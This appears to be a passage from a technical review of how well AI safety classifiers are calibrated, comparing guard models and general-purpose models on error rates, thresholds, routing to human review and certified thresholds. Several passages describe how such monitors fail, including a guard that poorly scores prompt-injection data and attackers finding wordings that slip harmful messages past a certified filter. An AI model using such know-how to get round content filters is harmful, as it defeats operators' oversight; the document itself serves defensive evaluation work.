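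Hu got much larger improvements by fitting temperatures for six general-purpose models on half of a pool of test items and measuring ECE on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.198 to 0.035. These models are not guards and started out very overconfident, which left more to correct. The two halves also came from the same seven datasets in the same proportions. An operator can get that advantage only by labeling a sample of the filter's own traffic.

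### When the best score goes to a poor filter

Hu's Safety-Flag test allows direct comparisons because every model judged the same items. Hu ranked five of the general-purpose models:

| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 1.506 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 2.441 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 1.263 |
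| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.730 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 1.422 |

OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE and the lowest logarithmic score of the five models, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. About half the items are harmful, and a forecast of 50% for every item, which uses no information about the message, has a logarithmic score of 0.693. OLMo-2-7B scores 0.730, so all five models' uncorrected probabilities score worse than that forecast.

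OLMo leads because its wrong answers were less confident, not because it tells messages apart better. If each model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, Gemma's logarithmic score would have fallen from 1.506 to 0.461, and OLMo's only from 0.730 to 0.628. An operator who plans to recalibrate a model should compare the candidates after recalibration, while one who will use the probabilities as they are should compare the uncorrected scores.

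OLMo's tendency to miss harm also depends on which letter stands for which answer. Hu asked each model to choose between (A) for flagging an item and (B) for leaving it alone. With these letters, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions in one dataset and wrongly flagged 3% of the moral ones. When the letters were swapped, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Gemma's main type of error also reversed on two of the three datasets. A temperature fitted with one version of the prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

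Good calibration and good ranking can come from different outputs of the same model. Hu found that confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than label-word probabilities for every general-purpose model. For OLMo, the expected calibration error was 0.040 for stated confidence and 0.127 for label-word probabilities. But the label-word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better in all six models, so they are more useful for choosing what a person should review.

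The four dedicated guards in the test had lower ECEs than the general-purpose models did on average, but some of them missed a lot of harm:

| Guard | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

These figures leave out the dataset on everyday morality, a subject content guards do not cover. WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage because their training data overlapped with one of the datasets. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are items its own rules allow.

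### When the probability answers a different question

A guard that is well calibrated for the question its developers had in mind can be badly wrong about the question an operator asks. Messoudi and Mansar found a clear case in October 2026, when they tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model and several models that return typed answers, including Jev. Four of their datasets concern safety. WildGuardMix and Aegis contain prompts to judge for harm, S-Labs contains prompt injections (text meant to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions), and ATBench contains records of safe and unsafe behavior by AI agents.

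| Brier score | WildGuardMix | Aegis | S-Labs | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stating the prevalence | 0.247 | 0.221 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.464 | not tested |
| Jev | 0.073 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.108 | 0.277 | 0.228 | 0.232 |
| Kev, as released | 0.186 | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.303 |
| Kev, after further training | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.028 | 0.099 |

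Qwen3Guard's Brier score is good on WildGuardMix, worse than a constant forecast on Aegis and very poor on S-Labs. Half of the S-Labs prompts are injections, so calling every prompt safe with complete certainty would score 0.50, barely worse than the guard's 0.464. But the guard's AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is 0.968, which means that a random injection has a 96.8% chance of getting a higher probability of harm than a random harmless prompt. Qwen3Guard judges whether content is harmful, and an injection may contain nothing harmful in itself. A likely explanation is that injections raise the guard's probability of harm only slightly, but consistently.

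Jev beats the constant forecast on all four datasets. It is well calibrated on WildGuardMix, with an ECE of 0.034, but less so on Aegis and S-Labs, where its ECE is about 0.18. Kev, a small open model built to imitate Jev, improved greatly on every dataset after 37 minutes of training on about 10,000 examples. Most of these examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the result shows how much a matched sample helps but doesn't show how Kev would do on unfamiliar messages.

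Guards that check replies can also end up scoring the prompt. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-Guard a blank reply, it assigned "safe" an average probability of 62% after harmless prompts and 29% after harmful ones. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe replies with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts raised the share of replies that Qwen3Guard flagged by 42 percentage points, WildGuard's by 31 and LLaDA-Guard's by 6. Such a filter could therefore flag a chatbot's polite refusal of a dangerous request.

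### From a probability to a threshold

Suppose a miss does *M* units of harm and a false alarm does *F*. If a message has a probability *p* of being harmful, allowing it has an expected cost of *pM* and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This rule gave the threshold of 0.25 in earlier examples, where a miss was three times as bad as a false alarm. It assumes that *p* is accurate.

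The temperatures in Safety-Flag show how much that assumption matters. Gemma's best temperature was 6.2, which turns a stated probability of 0.99 into 0.68. If this correction is right, a filter that applies the threshold of 0.25 to Gemma's original output blocks only content with a true probability of at least about 0.46. That would suit an operator who considers a miss only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. To block at a true probability of 0.25, the operator would have to set the threshold on the original output at about 0.001.

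Prevalence matters just as much. OLMo was the best of Hu's general-purpose models when one message in a hundred is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but having no filter at all would be better still. Counting a false alarm as one unit, the average costs per message are

no filter: 0.01 × 10 = 0.100

OLMo: 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.541 = 0.151

Llama Guard 3: 0.99 × 0.048 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.345 = 0.082

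OLMo would be worth using only if a miss were more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is probably too high for real traffic, because several of the datasets include harmless items written to look harmful. The operator could also raise OLMo's threshold. At its best threshold, a filter does no worse than no filter, because a high enough threshold blocks nothing.

Raising the threshold works only if the scores vary enough, and nearly all the scores from the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL are at 0 or 1. When Na allowed GuardReasoner-VL to flag only 1% of harmless content, it caught about a tenth as much harmful content as usual.

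An operator who wants to interrupt few harmless replies also needs a higher threshold for repeated checks than for a single check of the finished reply. When ResponseGuard checked replies after every sentence with a threshold of 0.50, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, typically 7% of the way through, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If each had an independent 5% chance of raising one, a harmless reply of seven sentences would have a 30% chance of being cut off.

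### Which messages a person should check

Human review adds a third option with its own cost, *R*. If reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when *R* is less than both *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that *p* lies between

*R* / *M* and 1 − *R* / *F*

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 3 and a human review as 0.3. To minimize expected loss, the filter should allow messages with a probability of harm below 0.10, block those above 0.70 and send the rest to a person. The choke question, at 0.40, should go to a person, because allowing it has an expected loss of 1.2 and blocking it 0.6, compared with 0.3 for a review. If a review counted as a loss of more than 0.75, either allowing or blocking would always be better than review.

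Hu's simpler rule sends to review the half of all items that the classifier is least confident about. It helps some classifiers much more than others, and Na also tested it on ResponseGuard. The table shows the error rates on all items and on the half that the classifier still handles alone. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the share of all errors that fell in the reviewed half. Choosing items at random would put 50% of the errors there.

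| Classifier | Error rate, all items | Error rate, remaining half | Errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard | 17.2% | 5.5% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

OLMo has the best ECE of the models Hu ranked but gains the least from review. Temperature scaling would not help, because it keeps the items in the same order. ResponseGuard's figures come from different data, which include images, so its tie with Qwen2.5-32B does not mean they are equally good.

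Few companies could afford to have people read half of all messages. Reviewing a smaller share still helps, and reviewers find the most errors per message when they start with the least confident classifications. For Gemma, the least confident fifth of the items contained 42% of the errors.

Sorting by confidence has a more serious flaw when the two kinds of error differ in cost. The classifier is least confident about messages with a probability of harm near 0.50. But if a miss costs 50 and the other costs stay the same, the filter should send every message with a probability between 0.006 and 0.70 to review. That range includes a message with a 1% chance of harm, even though the classifier is 99% confident that it is safe. An operator who fears misses should therefore choose messages for review by expected cost instead of confidence.

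### Thresholds certified on held-out messages

An operator who doesn't trust a classifier's probabilities can choose a threshold by counting errors on labeled messages. Messoudi and Mansar do this for a filter that has no human reviewers and blocks a message when in doubt. The operator sets a target, such as "at most 5% of the allowed messages may be harmful", and looks for the highest threshold that meets it. They use a statistical method called Learn Then Test:

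1. Make a list of possible thresholds without looking at the labeled messages reserved for this test.
2. Start with a low threshold. Count the reserved messages that the filter would allow, and how many of those are harmful.
3. Calculate how likely so few harmful messages would be if the true share were exactly at the target.
4. If this probability is at most 10%, certify the threshold and try the next higher one. Otherwise stop.
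5. Use the highest certified threshold. If there is none, block everything.

With a target of 5%, a threshold must allow at least 45 sampled messages if none of them is harmful, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10, and at least 77 if one is. The method guarantees that, for at least 90% of the samples an operator might draw, the true share of harmful messages among those allowed will be within the target.

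Messoudi and Mansar compared this method with two simpler rules. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the target, which would be safe if the probabilities were calibrated. The second rule picks the most permissive threshold that met the target on the reserved messages. They tested all three on 47 combinations of classifier and dataset, each with six targets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. Two of their six datasets concern document search rather than safety.

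| Rule | Settings where the filter allowed anything | Share of these that exceeded the target | Average excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the target | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Target met on reserved messages | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Certified threshold | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 |

The second rule fails about half the time because it sets a threshold right at the edge of the target, where the next sample is about as likely to be worse as better. Most of its misses are small, but the naive rule can miss by a wide margin. With the naive rule and a target of 5% on Aegis, 78% of the few prompts that the model Span-01 allowed were harmful.

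The certified thresholds exceeded the target in 12 settings, though some of these results may be due to chance in the test data. In 129 of the 282 settings, or 46%, no threshold passed and the filter had to block everything. With the 5% target, only 10 of the 47 combinations had a certified threshold. A better classifier reduces this problem. Kev had a certified threshold in 13 of 36 settings as released and in 31 after further training.

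Certification needs good ranking but not good calibration, so it can make a guard like Qwen3Guard usable on S-Labs. The target was for at most 15% of allowed prompts to be injections. The naive rule allowed almost every prompt, and 47.8% of those it allowed were injections. The certified threshold reduced this share to 13.5% while allowing 93.1% of the harmless prompts.

The naive rule can also be too strict. With Jev on WildGuardMix and the same target, it allowed 68.7% of harmless prompts, and only 3.3% of the prompts it allowed were harmful. The certified threshold allowed 96.8% of harmless prompts, and 12.8% of the prompts it allowed were harmful. The naive rule is stricter because, if the probabilities are calibrated, a threshold of 0.15 keeps each allowed message's probability of harm below 15%, which makes the average lower still, while the certified threshold limits only the average.

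This difference matters to an operator who has set a threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is, because a certificate shows only that the allowed messages meet a target on average, not that each one was worth allowing. Suppose a filter receives 900 messages with a 1% chance of harm and 100 with a 60% chance. About 69 of the 1,000 would be harmful, so allowing them all would meet a target of at most 10% harmful. But if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block the 100 messages at 60%.

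The targets in this study also make sense only for test sets where about half the messages are harmful. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that allows everything already meets a target of 5%. A useful target might then be 0.01%, and certifying it would take at least 23,025 allowed messages, none of them harmful.

The guarantee holds only if the reserved messages come from the same distribution as the messages in use. Messoudi and Mansar warn that their six English-language datasets do not show what happens when the traffic changes or attackers adapt. Suppose 30 of 1,000 messages a filter allows are harmful, well within a 5% target. If attackers find a wording that gets 100 more harmful messages through, 130 of 1,100 allowed messages are harmful, or about 12%, but the certificate stays the same. The operator has to repeat the procedure with newly labeled samples that include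 messages the filter would allow.

### Tests of category probabilities

None of the five studies scores a distribution over harm categories or a list of the most likely ones. An operator who wants to show a crisis line number when a guard puts the probability of self-harm at 0.08 cannot tell from these results whether that probability is accurate.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) gives an idea of what such a test could look like, although the chatbot classifiers it describes do not filter harmful content. They assign parts of mental-health conversations to 11 categories. The developers had given rare categories extra weight in training, which made the predicted probabilities for those categories much too high. To correct them, the researchers labeled 4,549 parts of conversations, choosing them partly by predicted probability and recording each one's chance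 of selection. They used separate portions of this sample to fit the correction, estimate error rates and check the results.

The correction was isotonic regression, which replaces the original probabilities with observed frequencies without reversing their order. It improved the Brier score for 10 of the 11 categories. In one category, the corrected probabilities still averaged 25.0% when the observed rate was 15.6%. An average over all the categories could easily have hidden this error. A safety team could use the same procedure for each harm category, but would need many more labels for the rarest ones. It would also have to check whether the probabilities accurately reflect which harms occur together, because this study scored each category separately.
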